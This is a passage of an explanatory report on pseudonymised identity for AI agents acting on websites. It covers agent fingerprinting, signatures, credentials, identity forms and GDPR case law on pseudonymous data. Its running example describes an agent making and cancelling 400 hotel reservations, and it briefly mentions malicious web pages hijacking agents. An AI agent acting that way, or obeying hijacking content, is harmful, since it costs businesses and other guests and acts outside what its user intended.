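# Pseudonymised identity for AI agents: accountability to third-party services without exposing users

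## AI agents, the parties behind them and what a service can see

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions on outside systems for someone, with little step-by-step direction. People and companies now send agents to websites to book rooms, buy goods, post messages and write code. The companies that run those websites usually have no contract with whoever sent the agent, and often can't tell who did. One proposed remedy is pseudonymised identity, in which the agent shows the website a stand-in identifier and someone else keeps the record connecting it to a real person or company. A website that suffers harm could then reach a responsible party without learning who sent the agent.

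### How an agent works and who stands behind it

*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as working in a loop. The software reads the current state of a page, the model chooses a step, the software carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next step. Some agents work from screenshots and move a mouse pointer, while others read the page's code. An agent can also skip the page and use an API, the interface a site provides for programs. The user types one instruction and may have no further part in the task. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, found that two browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, give the user no way to take part while a task is running.

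A user might ask a travel-booking agent to find a cheap hotel room in a busy week. A travel company runs the agent and wrote its instructions, and an AI lab supplies the underlying model. In one hour, the agent makes and cancels 400 reservations on a single hotel's site, perhaps because it keeps finding a slightly better rate. Each reservation takes a room off sale until it is cancelled, so other guests find the hotel full. The hotel's staff want this to stop, and they want to know who will pay for the losses.

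Four parties have a role here:

- The developer is the company that builds the model or the agent software: the AI lab.
- The deployer puts the agent into use and sets what it may do: the travel company.
- The user is the person on whose behalf the agent acts.
- The service is the website or platform on which it acts: the hotel site.

A further word, operator, means whichever developer or deployer is answerable for running a given agent. In this example that is the travel company.

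The list omits the agent itself because nobody can sue or bill it. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) write in *AI Identity* that an agent has no legal personhood, so any identity it carries derives from a person or organisation that has it.

Responsibility is hard to divide between developer and deployer because neither sees the whole system. Staufer and colleagues cite HubSpot's Breeze, a platform on which businesses configure their own agents. The platform cannot anticipate every use, and the business cannot inspect the underlying model's behaviour. Information is similarly divided in the hotel bookings case. The lab may have a log of what the model produced and the travel company has the instructions, but the hotel has only the 400 cancelled reservations.

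### What the hotel site sees

Quite a lot of data reaches the hotel, and most of it is about software.

| What reaches the hotel site | What the hotel can learn from it | What it still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| IP address | Whether the requests came from a data centre or a home connection | Who was using that connection |
| Browser details, such as the "user-agent" text in which a program describes itself | What kind of software is visiting, if the description is honest | Who runs the software |
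| Timing, mouse movement, typing | That a program is at work, and often which product | Whose instructions it is following |
| Account, guest name, payment details | Whatever somebody entered | Whether it is true |
| A digital signature, if there is one | That the holder of a certain key sent the request | Who that holder is, unless someone vouches for them |

An agent's behaviour on a site can help the service identify it. Kang and colleagues built a live website with five small tasks, such as one with a button that appears only when the pointer hovers over a panel. They logged everything that six agent products, some human visitors and three conventional crawlers did there. A simple classifier told all these visitors apart with 100% accuracy. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) ran seven agents and 56 students through mock flight-booking, shopping and forum pages. Browser details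 helped little where several agents shared the same browser, but typing, scrolling and mouse habits separated them well. Some agents paste text where a person would type it, or jump straight to a button with no pointer movement in between. The commercial bot detection of Cloudflare, which screens traffic for many websites, caught one of the seven agents.

So a hotel with the right tools can probably work out which product made the bookings. The evidence comes from controlled experiments on a handful of agents, and Wang and colleagues expect that later agents may behave more like people. Even if the method worked perfectly, the hotel would learn only that the visitor was, say, Browser Use, which has a great many users. Identifying the underlying model would help even less, because almost all of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families.

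The hotel can't rely on agents to announce themselves. Staufer and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, 21 of the 30 agents had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Seven published stable user-agent strings and IP ranges that a site could check against. Six used browser descriptions that resemble ordinary Chrome and connected from home or local networks. Only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests.

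Every hotel booking has a guest name, but the hotel can't rely on it to identify who was behind those 400 cancelled bookings. Hotels check names at the front desk, and nobody turns up for a cancelled reservation. The name might belong to the user or to an employee of the travel company, or the agent might have made it up, in which case it doesn't help the hotel identify anyone. If it is the user's real name, the user has lost their privacy before anyone has established that they did anything wrong.

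The hotel cannot see the chain of instructions behind the agent's actions, so it cannot tell whether the user asked for them, the travel company set a careless limit, the model made a mistake, or a malicious web page hijacked the agent. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes the same problem from the user's side. A user asks for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that nobody can cancel. The user cannot show which of the three agents was at fault. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that the user's side, the agent and the service each keep records under a shared trace identifier, so that an auditor can later join them up. They also warn against relying on the agent's own log, which cannot by itself prove anything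 to a third party.

### Identifiers, keys, signatures and credentials

An identifier is a label that distinguishes one thing from others, such as an account number or a web domain. It doesn't prove who is using it, since any program can send the words "ChatGPT Agent" in its user-agent text. Authentication checks that whoever presents an identifier is entitled to it. A password does this with a secret that both sides know, while a digital signature does it without a shared secret.

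To sign its requests, the travel company's computer first generates two linked numbers, a private key that the company keeps secret and a public key that it publishes. For each request to the hotel, the company's software feeds the request and the private key into a formula and attaches the result, which is the signature. The hotel feeds the request, the signature and the public key into a matching formula and gets a yes or a no. If anyone alters the signed part on the way, the answer is no. Nobody can feasibly calculate the private key from the public one, so a yes means that someone with the private key signed this request. ChatGPT Agent's signatures follow a published internet standard, HTTP Message Signatures, and an emerging scheme named Web Bot Auth builds on the same standard so that other agents can sign their requests too. Wang and colleagues object that all of this is voluntary,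 so a malicious operator will not sign.

The hotel cannot tell from a valid signature alone who holds the key, since anyone can generate a key pair. It can learn more from a credential, which is a signed statement about an agent or its operator that a service can check. An issuer the hotel trusts might state that the holder of a given public key is a registered travel company. The hotel checks the issuer's signature on the statement, then the agent's signature on the request. The statement need not contain a name. It can simply say that someone the issuer has verified stands behind the key, provided the hotel trusts the issuer's verification. Flanagan (2026) similarly argues in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that a service can establish that an agent has authority for an action without knowing the person who gave it.

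What the credential refers to also matters. Otsuka and colleagues separate four things that people confuse when they talk about an agent's identity: the trained model, the agent as configured, the particular copy running now, and the authority that a person or organisation has delegated to it. One configuration may run as thousands of copies at once, so the hotel would want to identify the running copy to halt the bookings. To recover its losses, it needs to identify the delegated authority, because only that leads back to somebody with legal standing.

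Otsuka and colleagues note that a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do, because the same model can produce different outputs from the same input. An agent with valid credentials can still make 400 reservations in an hour. Many agents also lack their own key. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are secret strings that work much like a shared password. If ten agents use the same key, their actions look alike in the log.

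### Company-run and self-run agents

In the hotel example, a travel company runs the agent, which makes it much easier to hold someone accountable without exposing the user. The company can sign every request in its own name, so the hotel knows whom to block, complain to or take to court. The company knows which of its many customers the agent is acting for, but the hotel doesn't need to.

The situation is different if the user downloads an open-source agent, pays an AI lab for access to a model, and runs the agent on a laptop at home. The user is then also the operator, so a credential that names the operator names the user, and there is no company between the user and the hotel to take the complaint. The hotel may not notice that it is dealing with an agent. Wang and colleagues point out that locally run agents can connect from home networks with generic browser descriptions, so neither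 the IP address nor the user-agent text distinguishes them from people.

Self-run agents are therefore the hard case, and they are not rare. Seven of the 30 products in Staufer and colleagues' index, including Browser Use, have an open-source agent framework. Some agents fall between self-run and company-run. Anthropic's Claude for Chrome is a company's product that works inside the user's own browser. Anthropic could in principle vouch for it, but the user starts it on their own machine. Whether Anthropic or the user is the operator is a question for contracts and courts, not technology.

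Users may not want a service to know who they are, even though one hotel booking is rarely much of a secret. Flanagan's examples are people who use an agent because of a disability, to manage a medical condition, or to look for new work without their present clients finding out. An agent's requests can also reveal more than a person's browsing does. An instruction to find a flight that suits a certain illness, stays under a certain price and arrives in time for a job interview reveals far more about the user than visits to several airline sites would. If several services receive the same identifier for the same person, they can combine what they know about that person.

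### Two halves of one question

An identity scheme for agents has to let the hotel reach someone answerable for the 400 reservations while keeping the user hidden from the hotel. Meeting only one of these requirements is easy, since a site can identify users by demanding a passport scan from every visitor, or protect users' privacy by letting everyone in without checks. Meeting both is hard, especially for self-run agents. A name on file is not enough to make someone answerable, because that person must also be able to stop the agent or make good the damage. Hiding the user is a matter of degree. The hotel might see a legal name, a customer number that means something at only one site, or a pseudonym whose link to the legal name is held by someone else.

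Standards bodies and policy groups took up agent identity in 2026, mostly focusing on accountability. In April, *AI agents cannot be governed without their own digital identity* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, called on the EU to build an identity infrastructure for agents. It argues that European digital identity rules assume only humans and legally constituted organisations take part in digital life, and that rules about agents' actions are unreliable without a way to attribute those actions. It does not discuss how to shield the user. In May, participants in an international exchange on AI safety in Singapore discussed how to manage agents, and "traceable identity" became one of the ten resulting principles. It requires that people can establish which agent did what, with what authorisation and on whose behalf, which, read strictly, means identifying the user.

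Engineers are at an earlier stage. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, held IETF 127 in San Francisco from 14 to 20 November 2026, and Flanagan reports that identifying agents was a recurring theme there. In May, Kühlewind (2026) had requested a session on auditing in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, arguing that existing logs and authorisation systems do not fit together well enough to show who initiated an action and under what authority. The IETF declined the request in July, but the session took place in November to discuss whether to form a working group and what it should cover. The agenda excluded presentations of solutions, set aside half an hour for open discussion of scope, and gave privacy and the architecture overview a shared ten-minute slot.

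An early charter text, circulated on IETF mailing lists as *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*, begins its list of problems with the difficulty of attributing actions to "a specific user, agent instance, or delegation context". A hotel dealing with a company-run agent could manage without identifying the user. Flanagan worries that the information that services exchange to trust an agent will end up identifying its user, even if nobody intends it to.

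## Three forms of identity: publicly recognised, domain-specific and pseudonymised

A service that wants someone to answer for an agent's actions must decide what kind of identifier to ask for, and that choice determines much of what it learns about the user. *Identification for Accountability vs Privacy* (Pope and Goodell, 2022) sorts the options into three forms. The paper covers natural persons (human beings, as opposed to companies) who identify themselves to websites, and does not discuss AI agents. Applying the three forms to the hotel's 400 cancelled reservations therefore extends the proposal, and some parts of it fit agents better than others.

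### Two basic forms and a third made from them

Pope and Goodell begin with the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, whose data-minimisation principle limits personal data to what is necessary for a given purpose. They accept accountability as such a purpose, since a website may need to trace a person who misuses it. But the website should receive only the data that accountability requires. For example, a site that only needs to recognise returning customers has no grounds to ask for a passport.

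Pope and Goodell base their definition of identity on an international standard, ISO/IEC's *IT Security and Privacy* (2019). An identity is a set of attributes related to an entity, so one person has many identities. A domain, in this sense, is the environment where the entity can use those attributes to identify itself, such as one company's login system, and is unrelated to web domains.

A publicly recognised identity is a set of attributes that singles out a person in the public domain. A taxpayer, driving licence or passport number qualifies, and so may an email address if the public knows whose it is. A domain-specific identity singles someone out only within one context. Pope and Goodell's examples are a customer number and a cookie, which a website stores in a visitor's browser to recognise it again. On their spectrum, a publicly recognised identity is at the accountability end and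 exposes the person to privacy risks. A domain-specific identity with no outside links is at the privacy end and provides little or no accountability beyond its domain.

The third form is pseudonymised identity. Under the GDPR, pseudonymisation means processing personal data so that nobody can attribute it to a particular person without additional information, which the organisation keeps separately and safeguards. Pope and Goodell apply this to the identifier itself. A person registers with a system once, by presenting a publicly recognised identity or by showing documents for someone to check. The system stores those details separately and uses a pseudonym for everyday transactions. The pseudonym alone doesn't reveal the person's name, but a linking record connects it to the stored details, so whoever has that record can find the person after a dispute.

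A pseudonymised identity therefore falls between the other two forms, with some privacy and some accountability. Both benefits are "contingent upon trust in the security" of the organisations that control the identity data, and on those organisations not misusing the data. Security here includes how they run their business and what the law requires of them. A careless or corrupt record-keeper can expose the person. If the record is lost, nobody can be held to account. Pope and Goodell state this condition without testing it, and it is the premise that most needs testing before anyone relies on the scheme for AI agents.

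### From a full certificate to a one-time number

The worked examples feature Jean Schmidt, a citizen of Atlantis who has a digital identity wallet, which is an app that stores credentials and presents them to websites. The seven cases range from full disclosure to almost none.

| What the site receives | Who can trace it to a person | Can the site connect one visit to the next? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. One certificate with wallet number, full name, date of birth and country | The site itself | Yes |
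| 2. Wallet number, plus a signed statement of name and country | The site itself | Yes |
| 3. Wallet number alone | The authorities, and anyone with records of the wallet's other transactions | Yes |
| 4. Bank customer number, issued after full registration | The bank | Yes |
| 5. Gambler number, plus a signed statement of age | The body that attested the age | Yes |
| 6. Cookie | Nobody, in any meaningful way | Yes |
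| 7. One-time transaction number | Nobody | No |

Removing the name in the third case adds less privacy over the second than it appears to, because Schmidt uses the same wallet everywhere, including on sites that did ask for a name. Any of those sites can link wallet 1234 to Schmidt, so a hotel that receives the wallet number without a name could get the name from an airline. Pope and Goodell conclude that an authority, another website, an intermediary or some combination of them could easily identify the holder. Reuse has made the pseudonym close to a public identity, without anyone having to open a linking record.

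Wallet designers have since moved away from such numbers. In the EU's wallet, each pseudonym works on only one website, according to *A Brief Note on Cryptographic Pseudonyms for Anonymous Credentials* (2025). The aim is to let users hold several pseudonyms on the same site, for instance to keep family purchases on Amazon separate from business orders. The German government's wallet design, in *Privacy and Security*, calls for credentials that sites cannot link across presentations, even through details such as timestamps and version numbers. A site that needs to recognise a returning user should rely on a pseudonym.

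Designers of agent identity could easily repeat the mistake. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) build a formal model of agent identity from domains and attributes, much as Pope and Goodell do for people. Each agent has a decentralised identifier (a label tied to a key pair), which it must show in every interaction even when it withholds everything else. In their worked example, one agent uses the same label on a financial trading platform and in a supply chain. Its record on the trading platform also includes the identifier of its owner, Alice. The label therefore has the same weakness as wallet 1234, because a supply-chain partner who sees only the label could compare records with a trader and find out that the agent is Alice's.

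The bank in the fourth case avoids this by issuing its own number. Schmidt opens an account with a name, date of birth and address, as anti-money-laundering rules require. The bank then issues customer number 5678, and later payments identify Schmidt only by that number. The number means nothing outside the bank, but the bank can trace it to Schmidt and give the details to the authorities. This is the clearest example of pseudonymised identity. The bank can also link every payment under 5678 to Schmidt's name, so the pseudonym gives no privacy from the bank.

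In the fifth case, a gambling site issues gambler number 24589 and needs proof that the player is old enough. A trust service provider, a body that issues signed attestations under EU rules, checks the player's identity and signs a statement that gambler 24589 is 22. The site learns the player's age and can follow the betting history under that number, but it doesn't have the player's name and can't find it by itself, because only the provider knows who the number belongs to. As a by-product, the age check makes the player traceable through the provider, which also learns that this person gambles.

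### What each form lets the hotel do

Suppose the hotel insists on a legal name and tax number. If the agent supplies the user's, the hotel can bill that person, sue, refuse all future bookings and warn other hotels, even if the user did nothing wrong. If the agent supplies the travel company's registered name instead, the hotel can do the same to the company and learns nothing about the user. Data minimisation protects people, so a company loses none of the privacy it protects by naming itself, unless the company is in effect one person. The operator's name may well be all the hotel needs when a company runs the agent, but when users run their own agents, the operator's name is the user's name.

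With an unlinked number, say agent 7731, the hotel can see that all 400 reservations came from one agent. Staff can then cap its bookings, ask it for a deposit or block it. That could stop the damage, and a deposit could cover part of the loss. But if new numbers are free, the same agent can return the next morning as 7732, and the hotel has nobody to bill.

If there is a linking record behind agent 7731, the hotel can do all of this and can also send the number and its booking logs to the linking party, the organisation that holds the record. It can ask that organisation to name whoever is responsible or to pass on a claim, but it cannot look up the name itself. If the linking party refuses, closes down or has lost the record, the hotel can do only what it could with an unlinked number. The hotel cannot tell from the number alone whether a record exists. It needs a credential from an issuer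 it trusts to confirm that.

### API keys, agent names and web domains

Pope and Goodell's vocabulary can be applied to agents fairly easily. ISO/IEC's examples of entities include organisations, software applications and websites, and the final draft of the standard's next edition, ISO/IEC's *IT Security and Privacy* (2024), keeps these examples. However, the identifiers agents use today were not designed with the three forms in mind, and several could belong to more than one.

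An API key is domain-specific, because only the service that issued it recognises it. It is also pseudonymised if it is tied to a verified billing account, because the issuer's records then link it to a person or company, as they do for customer number 5678. A key that anyone can get with a throwaway email address can't be traced this way. In both cases, the key identifies an account rather than an agent. The key that a self-run agent uses to reach its AI model doesn't help the hotel either, because the agent shows that key only to the AI lab.

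A public agent name such as "ChatGPT Agent" is publicly recognised in the everyday sense, but it identifies a product. If the name comes with a valid signature, the hotel can trace it to OpenAI, though not to a running copy or a user. Ramil and colleagues call attributes that many agents share "partial identifiers". Their example is a hash of the model's weights, a kind of fingerprint that is identical for every agent built from the same release. An agent name works the same way. It is a publicly recognised identity for the developer, so it is enough for accountability only when the developer is also the operator.

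A web domain can take any of the three forms. If an established travel company signs its agents' requests under its main web address, the hotel has a publicly recognised identity for the operator. If Jean Schmidt runs an agent at home and signs under a web domain containing that name, the user is as exposed as with a full certificate. Pope and Goodell make a similar point about email addresses, which become publicly recognised identities once people know whose they are. A newly registered web domain whose owner keeps their details private is closer to a pseudonym, with the registrar as the linking party. If the registrar never checked those details, it may only be able to link the domain to a false name, and the domain then gives the hotel little more than a cookie would.

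### Where "the domain" is when three organisations are involved

Pope and Goodell define a pseudonymised identity as one whose identifying details, apart from the pseudonym, stay within the domain. That is clear enough for a bank, which issues the customer number, accepts it and holds the linking record. In the hotel's case, a travel company runs the agent, the hotel receives its requests and a third body may vouch for one to the other, so the definition gives different results depending on whose system counts as the domain.

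The hotel itself could hold the identity data. Users would register with the hotel, which would keep their identity documents in a separate, restricted store and give each user's agent a customer number. This satisfies the definition of pseudonymisation, because keeping data separately does not require a second organisation. But it would hide users' identities only from the hotel's booking system and front-desk staff. The hotel as a company would still know who every user was, and a user whose agent compares prices at 30 hotels would have to give each one a copy of their passport.

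If the domain is the travel company's, the company issues the number and keeps the customer list, and the hotel is outside the domain. The user is now properly hidden from the hotel, so the hotel depends on what Pope and Goodell call accountability outside the domain. The weakness is that the travel company has an interest in the outcome. It may have set the careless limit that led to 400 reservations, and the hotel would be relying on it for a record that helps establish who was at fault. The bank in Pope and Goodell's example doesn't have this conflict of interest, because it is tracing a customer and has no part in the dispute.

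The remaining option is an independent body, as in the gambling example. This does not strictly fit the formal definition, which describes the bank well, because the trust service provider is outside the gambling site's domain and the identifying details never enter that domain. Yet of the seven cases, the gambling example is the closest to what a service dealing with unknown agents would want. The two-layer scheme builds on the same separation by having different parties hold the pseudonym and the verified identity.

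An independent body would presumably vouch for agents at many hotels, which brings back the problem of reuse. ISO/IEC calls an identity that works in several domains a federated identity. If an agent has the same number, say 7731, at every hotel, the hotels can pool their records, and if any one of them lets slip who the user is, the user can be identified at all of them. To prevent that, the body would have to give the agent a different number for each hotel.

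### Whether one line is enough

A linking record adds accountability without changing anything the site sees. A single spectrum from privacy to accountability therefore describes pseudonymised identity less well than it describes the choice between a passport number and an unlinked cookie. In Pope and Goodell's examples, the gambler number and the cookie are both 24589. Each site has a meaningless number with a history attached, and the gambling site also knows the player's age. Only the gambler number can be traced to a person, through the linking record.

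*Flood Control on the Information Ocean* (Froomkin, 1996) separates whether an author gives a name from whether others can find out who the author is. This gives four types of communication: traceable anonymous, untraceable anonymous, traceable pseudonymous and untraceable pseudonymous. TeachPrivacy, a privacy blog, draws a similar distinction and favours traceable anonymity, where people may speak without giving their names but others can identify them for a compelling reason.

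Traceable anonymity is missing from the seven examples and is hard to place on the spectrum. If an agent shows the hotel a fresh number for every booking while a linking party keeps a record of all the numbers, the hotel cannot connect one booking with another, so the user has more privacy from it than a cookie would give. There is also more accountability than with a cookie, because each booking can be traced to a verified person. Gaining both should be impossible if privacy and accountability are opposite ends of one scale. However, the hotel could no longer see that 400 reservations came from the same agent, and so could not cap or block it. Recognising an agent and tracing it are different kinds of accountability. Pope and Goodell partly allow for this when they describe the cookie as accountable within its domain through reuse, but their spectrum represents only one kind.

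Privacy similarly depends on who is looking. In *A Revised Classification of Anonymity Levels*, Pleva (2012) argues that rating a system's anonymity requires first specifying whom the user trusts. A credit card number gives "revocable" anonymity if the user trusts the bank, which can trace the number to them, and "apparent" anonymity if not, even though the number and the bank's records are the same in both cases. Pleva still ranks anonymity on five levels, so a single scale is still useful, but a system's place on it changes with the list of trusted parties.

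Froomkin's account of anon.penet.fi, a Finnish email relay of the 1990s, shows how much can depend on one such party. The relay handled about 8,000 messages a day, gave each user a numbered alias and kept an index of the real addresses. In February 1995 the Church of Scientology, which alleged that a user had posted a stolen file, got the Finnish police to demand that user's identity. The operator, Johan Helsingius, gave it up because he believed the police would otherwise seize the whole database. The user's privacy had depended on the index, and people reading the posts could not tell from the alias how secure the index was.

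A linking party can also learn too much about a user, even if it reveals nothing to anyone. *A Public Comment on NCCoE's White Paper on Privacy-Enhancing Identity Brokers* (2016) sets out two standards for a broker that passes identity information between users and websites. The weaker standard is that the broker sees no identifier that persists when a user moves from one site to another. The stronger is that it cannot tell whether any two transactions come from the same user, even at the same site. The provider in the gambling example meets neither standard if it attests the same person's age at several sites. A body that approved every visit an agent made could end up with a list of the user's hotels, clinics and job interviews that no single service could compile.

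He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, describe a Chinese national scheme whose privacy also varies with the observer, so it cannot be placed at a single point on a spectrum. They argue that an agent can be linked to a verified person without revealing that person to any business, and under their design a hotel would see no name. The hotel could still connect all of an agent's signed calls, because the agent uses the same identifier within one service. They acknowledge that anonymity from the state is conditional, because the authorities can compel the two agencies that each hold half of the link between agent and person.

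Some accountable pseudonyms don't need a linking party. Pleva's category of "forfeitable" anonymity covers systems such as electronic cash, in which spending the same coin twice automatically exposes the spender. Nobody holds an index, so the trust condition largely no longer applies. This works for offences that software can detect, which might conceivably include exceeding a limit on open reservations. It wouldn't help if the hotel complained that the travel company was negligent.

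An identifier's position on the spectrum can also change with use. Mourby and Mackey (2024), in *Identity, Profiles and Pseudonyms in the Digital Environment*, argue that a pseudonym alone gives no basis for judging a person, but a profile built up under it does. They expect data from a long-running tracking cookie to be much harder to anonymise than a plain log of visits, even if both use masked addresses. An agent that books under one number for three years may start near the privacy end of the spectrum, but it will move away from that end as its profile grows. Pope and Goodell consider only the effect of the identifier, and explicitly exclude what someone might learn from network traffic or the content of a transaction. An agent that asks for a step-free room beside a cancer hospital for six weeks reveals a good deal about its user to the hotel, even if it uses a pseudonym.

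## When an agent's pseudonym is personal data

The hotel can build up a long record on agent 7731 without ever seeing a name. The GDPR applies to that record only if the number counts as personal data. In that case, the hotel needs a legal basis for its logs, must eventually delete them and owes duties to a user it cannot name. EU case law has been clear since September 2025 that the same number can be personal data for one organisation and not for another.

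### The tests in the GDPR

Article 4(1) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person, meaning a human being who can be identified directly or indirectly. It lists identification numbers and online identifiers among the things that can identify someone, so a meaningless number is not automatically exempt.

Recital 26, part of the explanatory text before the GDPR's articles, gives the test for whether a person is "identifiable". The test covers all the means that the controller (whoever decides why and how to process the data) or another person is reasonably likely to use to identify someone, given the cost, the time and the technology. One such means is singling out, which is telling one person apart from everyone else. If nobody is identifiable by this test, the data is anonymous and the GDPR does not apply.

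Pseudonymisation, defined in Article 4(5) of the GDPR, is a safeguard that does not exempt controllers from the regulation. The GDPR does not require every controller to pseudonymise, but the EDPB's *Guidelines 01/2025 on Pseudonymisation* (2025) note that some will have to in order to satisfy the data-minimisation principle in Article 5(1)(c). The EDPB, or European Data Protection Board, brings together the EU's national data protection authorities.

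Article 11 covers a controller that holds personal data without knowing whose it is. The controller need not collect a name merely to comply with the GDPR. If it can show that it cannot identify the person, most of that person's rights, including access and deletion, no longer apply unless the person supplies identifying information. Stalla-Bourdillon (2025), in *The EDPB 01/2025 Guidelines on Pseudonymisation*, observes that people may therefore have fewer chances to intervene, although Article 11 does not suspend the right to object. The article might suit agents rather well, because a user could have the agent sign an access request with the private key for 7731, and the hotel could release the records for that number without learning a name.

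### The pseudonymisation domain

The GDPR does not specify who must be unable to trace a pseudonym. Under the EDPB's guidelines, the controller decides this by defining a "pseudonymisation domain", which consists of the people and organisations that are to handle the data without being able to attribute it to anyone. Whoever may use the linking record is by definition outside the domain.

The EDPB uses "domain" in almost the opposite sense to Pope and Goodell, whose domain contains the identifying details. If the travel company pseudonymises its customers before its agent contacts the hotel, the EDPB's domain is the hotel. The travel company and any linking party are outside it, because they can look up the customers' names.

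The controller must then alter the data so that it no longer points to a person, keep the linking record away from everyone in the domain, and take technical and organisational measures to stop anyone in the domain from working out the person's identity another way. The last requirement is the most demanding, because the EDPB looks at all the data and not only at the pseudonym. If the travel company replaces a customer's name with 7731 but leaves the customer's email address in the booking form, it has not pseudonymised the data. The EDPB also expects the controller to allow for outside information that others could reasonably obtain, such as posts on a public forum.

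The EDPB adopted these guidelines as a consultation draft on 16 January 2025. In *EDPB advises on pseudonymisation for GDPR compliance* (2025), Privacy Laws & Business expected a final version that year and noted that organisations still had little guidance for judging whether their pseudonymisation works. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the EDPB was still revising the text in February 2026. The EDPB appears not to have adopted a final version by December.

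### EDPS v Single Resolution Board

The leading judgment arose from the failure of Spain's Banco Popular, which the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, wound up in 2017. The SRB later invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they deserved compensation. They registered with proof of identity, then submitted comments through an online form. The SRB gave each comment a 33-character code and sent 1,104 of the comments, with their codes, to the accounting firm Deloitte, which had valued the bank. Only the SRB could use the codes to find out who had written each comment.

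Five people complained that the SRB's privacy notice had not mentioned Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU bodies, agreed that the SRB should have told them. The SRB replied that Deloitte had not received personal data, because Deloitte could not identify anyone. The EU's General Court sided with the SRB in 2023, and the EDPS appealed.

On 4 September 2025, in case C-413/23 P, the Court of Justice ruled that pseudonymised data is not personal for a recipient who cannot identify the person it relates to. The recipient must be unable either to undo the pseudonymisation or to identify the person in another way, such as by cross-checking against other data. The Court rejected the EDPS's argument that pseudonymised data remains personal for everyone as long as the linking record exists somewhere. The ruling applied the data protection regulation for EU bodies,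 whose definition of personal data matches the GDPR's.

The same comment can therefore be personal data at the SRB but not at Deloitte, because identifiability depends on what the holder can do as well as on what the data contains. The SRB can search its registration database for the code and find a name, while Deloitte, which lacks the database, may be unable to link the code to anyone. The Court did not decide whether Deloitte could have identified anyone.

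The SRB still lost on the privacy notice. The duty to name recipients arises when an organisation collects the data, and the Court assessed it from that organisation's position. The comments were personal data for the SRB, so it had to mention Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify who wrote them. The Court set aside the General Court's judgment and sent the case back. For the travel company, this means telling customers which hotels receive their data, or at least that hotels do, even if each hotel sees only a number.

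The comparison between Deloitte and the hotel is imperfect, because Deloitte was valuing a bank and had no reason to want the commenters' names. A hotel that has lost the use of its rooms wants a name, or at least wants someone else to be able to find one.

### Companies, sole traders and people who run their own agents

The GDPR protects only natural persons, and Recital 14 excludes data about legal persons, including a company's name, legal form and contact details. If the pseudonym 7731 stands for the travel company and all its customers' agents use it, it is information about the company. The hotel can log it, publish it or share it with other hotels without affecting anyone's data protection rights, provided the rest of the log does not identify a user.

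The exemption has limits. In *Volker und Markus Schecke* (2010), the Court of Justice held that a legal person can claim data protection if its official name identifies a natural person, as a partnership's name might. In C-710/23, a 2025 case about the Czech health ministry, it held that the name, signature and contact details of someone who represents a company are personal data. A credential should therefore name the travel company and give a general complaints address, not an employee's personal email address.

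A sole trader's business is not legally separate from its owner, so its trading name and tax number are information about the owner. The GDPR therefore protects a sole trader's details as it protects those of a user who runs an agent at home.

### The hotel example, party by party

Whether 7731 is personal data depends on who holds it and what it stands for. The table assumes each user has a separate number, so the answers for a company-run agent change if one number covers the whole company.

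| Party | Travel company runs the agent | User runs the agent at home |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel site | Depends on whether the hotel has a realistic way to identify the user | Same test, but there is no company in between, so personal in most cases |
| Deployer | Personal: the travel company has the customer list | The user is the deployer |
| Developer | Personal if the instructions, or other data it holds, reveal the user | Personal if the AI lab can match the number to a billing account |
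| Linking party | Personal if its record leads to a user, even in two steps | Personal |

The deployer is in the same position as the SRB. It issued the number and knows the customer, so it has to treat everything filed under that number as personal data.

The position of the AI lab that developed the model is less obvious, because the lab may never need the pseudonym. But an agent that works from screenshots or page text sends the model whatever is on the page, which could include a booking confirmation showing 7731. The model may also receive the user's instruction, perhaps with a name or home address. If the lab processes this data only on the travel company's behalf, it is a processor, and Article 28 requires a contract that controls what it does with the data. If it uses the data for its own purposes, it is a controller and is itself responsible for that use. When users run the agent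 themselves, the lab usually has a payment card on file, so it can identify them more easily than the hotel can.

The linking party has the clearest duties. The EDPB treats tables and cryptographic keys that link pseudonyms to people as "additional information" that may itself be personal data. A table that leads to a user is clearly personal data. A linking party that holds only company names has much less to protect, although an investigator could still use the travel company's customer list to identify the user.

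Whether an agent's pseudonym is personal data for the hotel depends on details that have little to do with the identity scheme. Once a guest completes a stay booked under 7731, the hotel can link a name to that number, and every earlier search and cancellation in the log becomes information about an identifiable person. The guest might be a friend of the user, but the friend's name would still make the user much easier to identify. Hotels therefore have a weak case for calling agents' pseudonyms anonymous. A price-comparison site that never takes a name or a payment has a much stronger case, although users' habits may still identify them.

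The number 7731 may be personal data even if the hotel sees only that number, the 400 reservations were all under invented names, and no linking record exists. By capping or blocking 7731, the hotel singles out one user, which Recital 26 counts as a means of identification. Stalla-Bourdillon reads *IAB Europe*, a 2024 judgment about online advertising, as going further, so that an identifier need only distinguish one person from another where the processing makes it possible to profile people. On that view, a hotel that scores agents by their booking history is handling personal data whenever a score belongs to one user. The reading is contested, and *EDPS v SRB* gives more weight to whether the holder can find out who the person is.

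### If a court can order an opening

In *Breyer* (2016), the Court of Justice considered German federal websites that logged visitors' IP addresses, including "dynamic" ones that change from one connection to the next. The website operator could not identify a visitor from the address alone, but the visitor's internet provider could. The Court held that the addresses were personal data for the operator if it had legal means of identifying visitors with the provider's help. The Court pointed to German law, which allowed an operator to go to the authorities after a cyberattack, and the authorities could then get the information from the provider. The operator did not need to have suffered an attack or to be able to demand the name directly.

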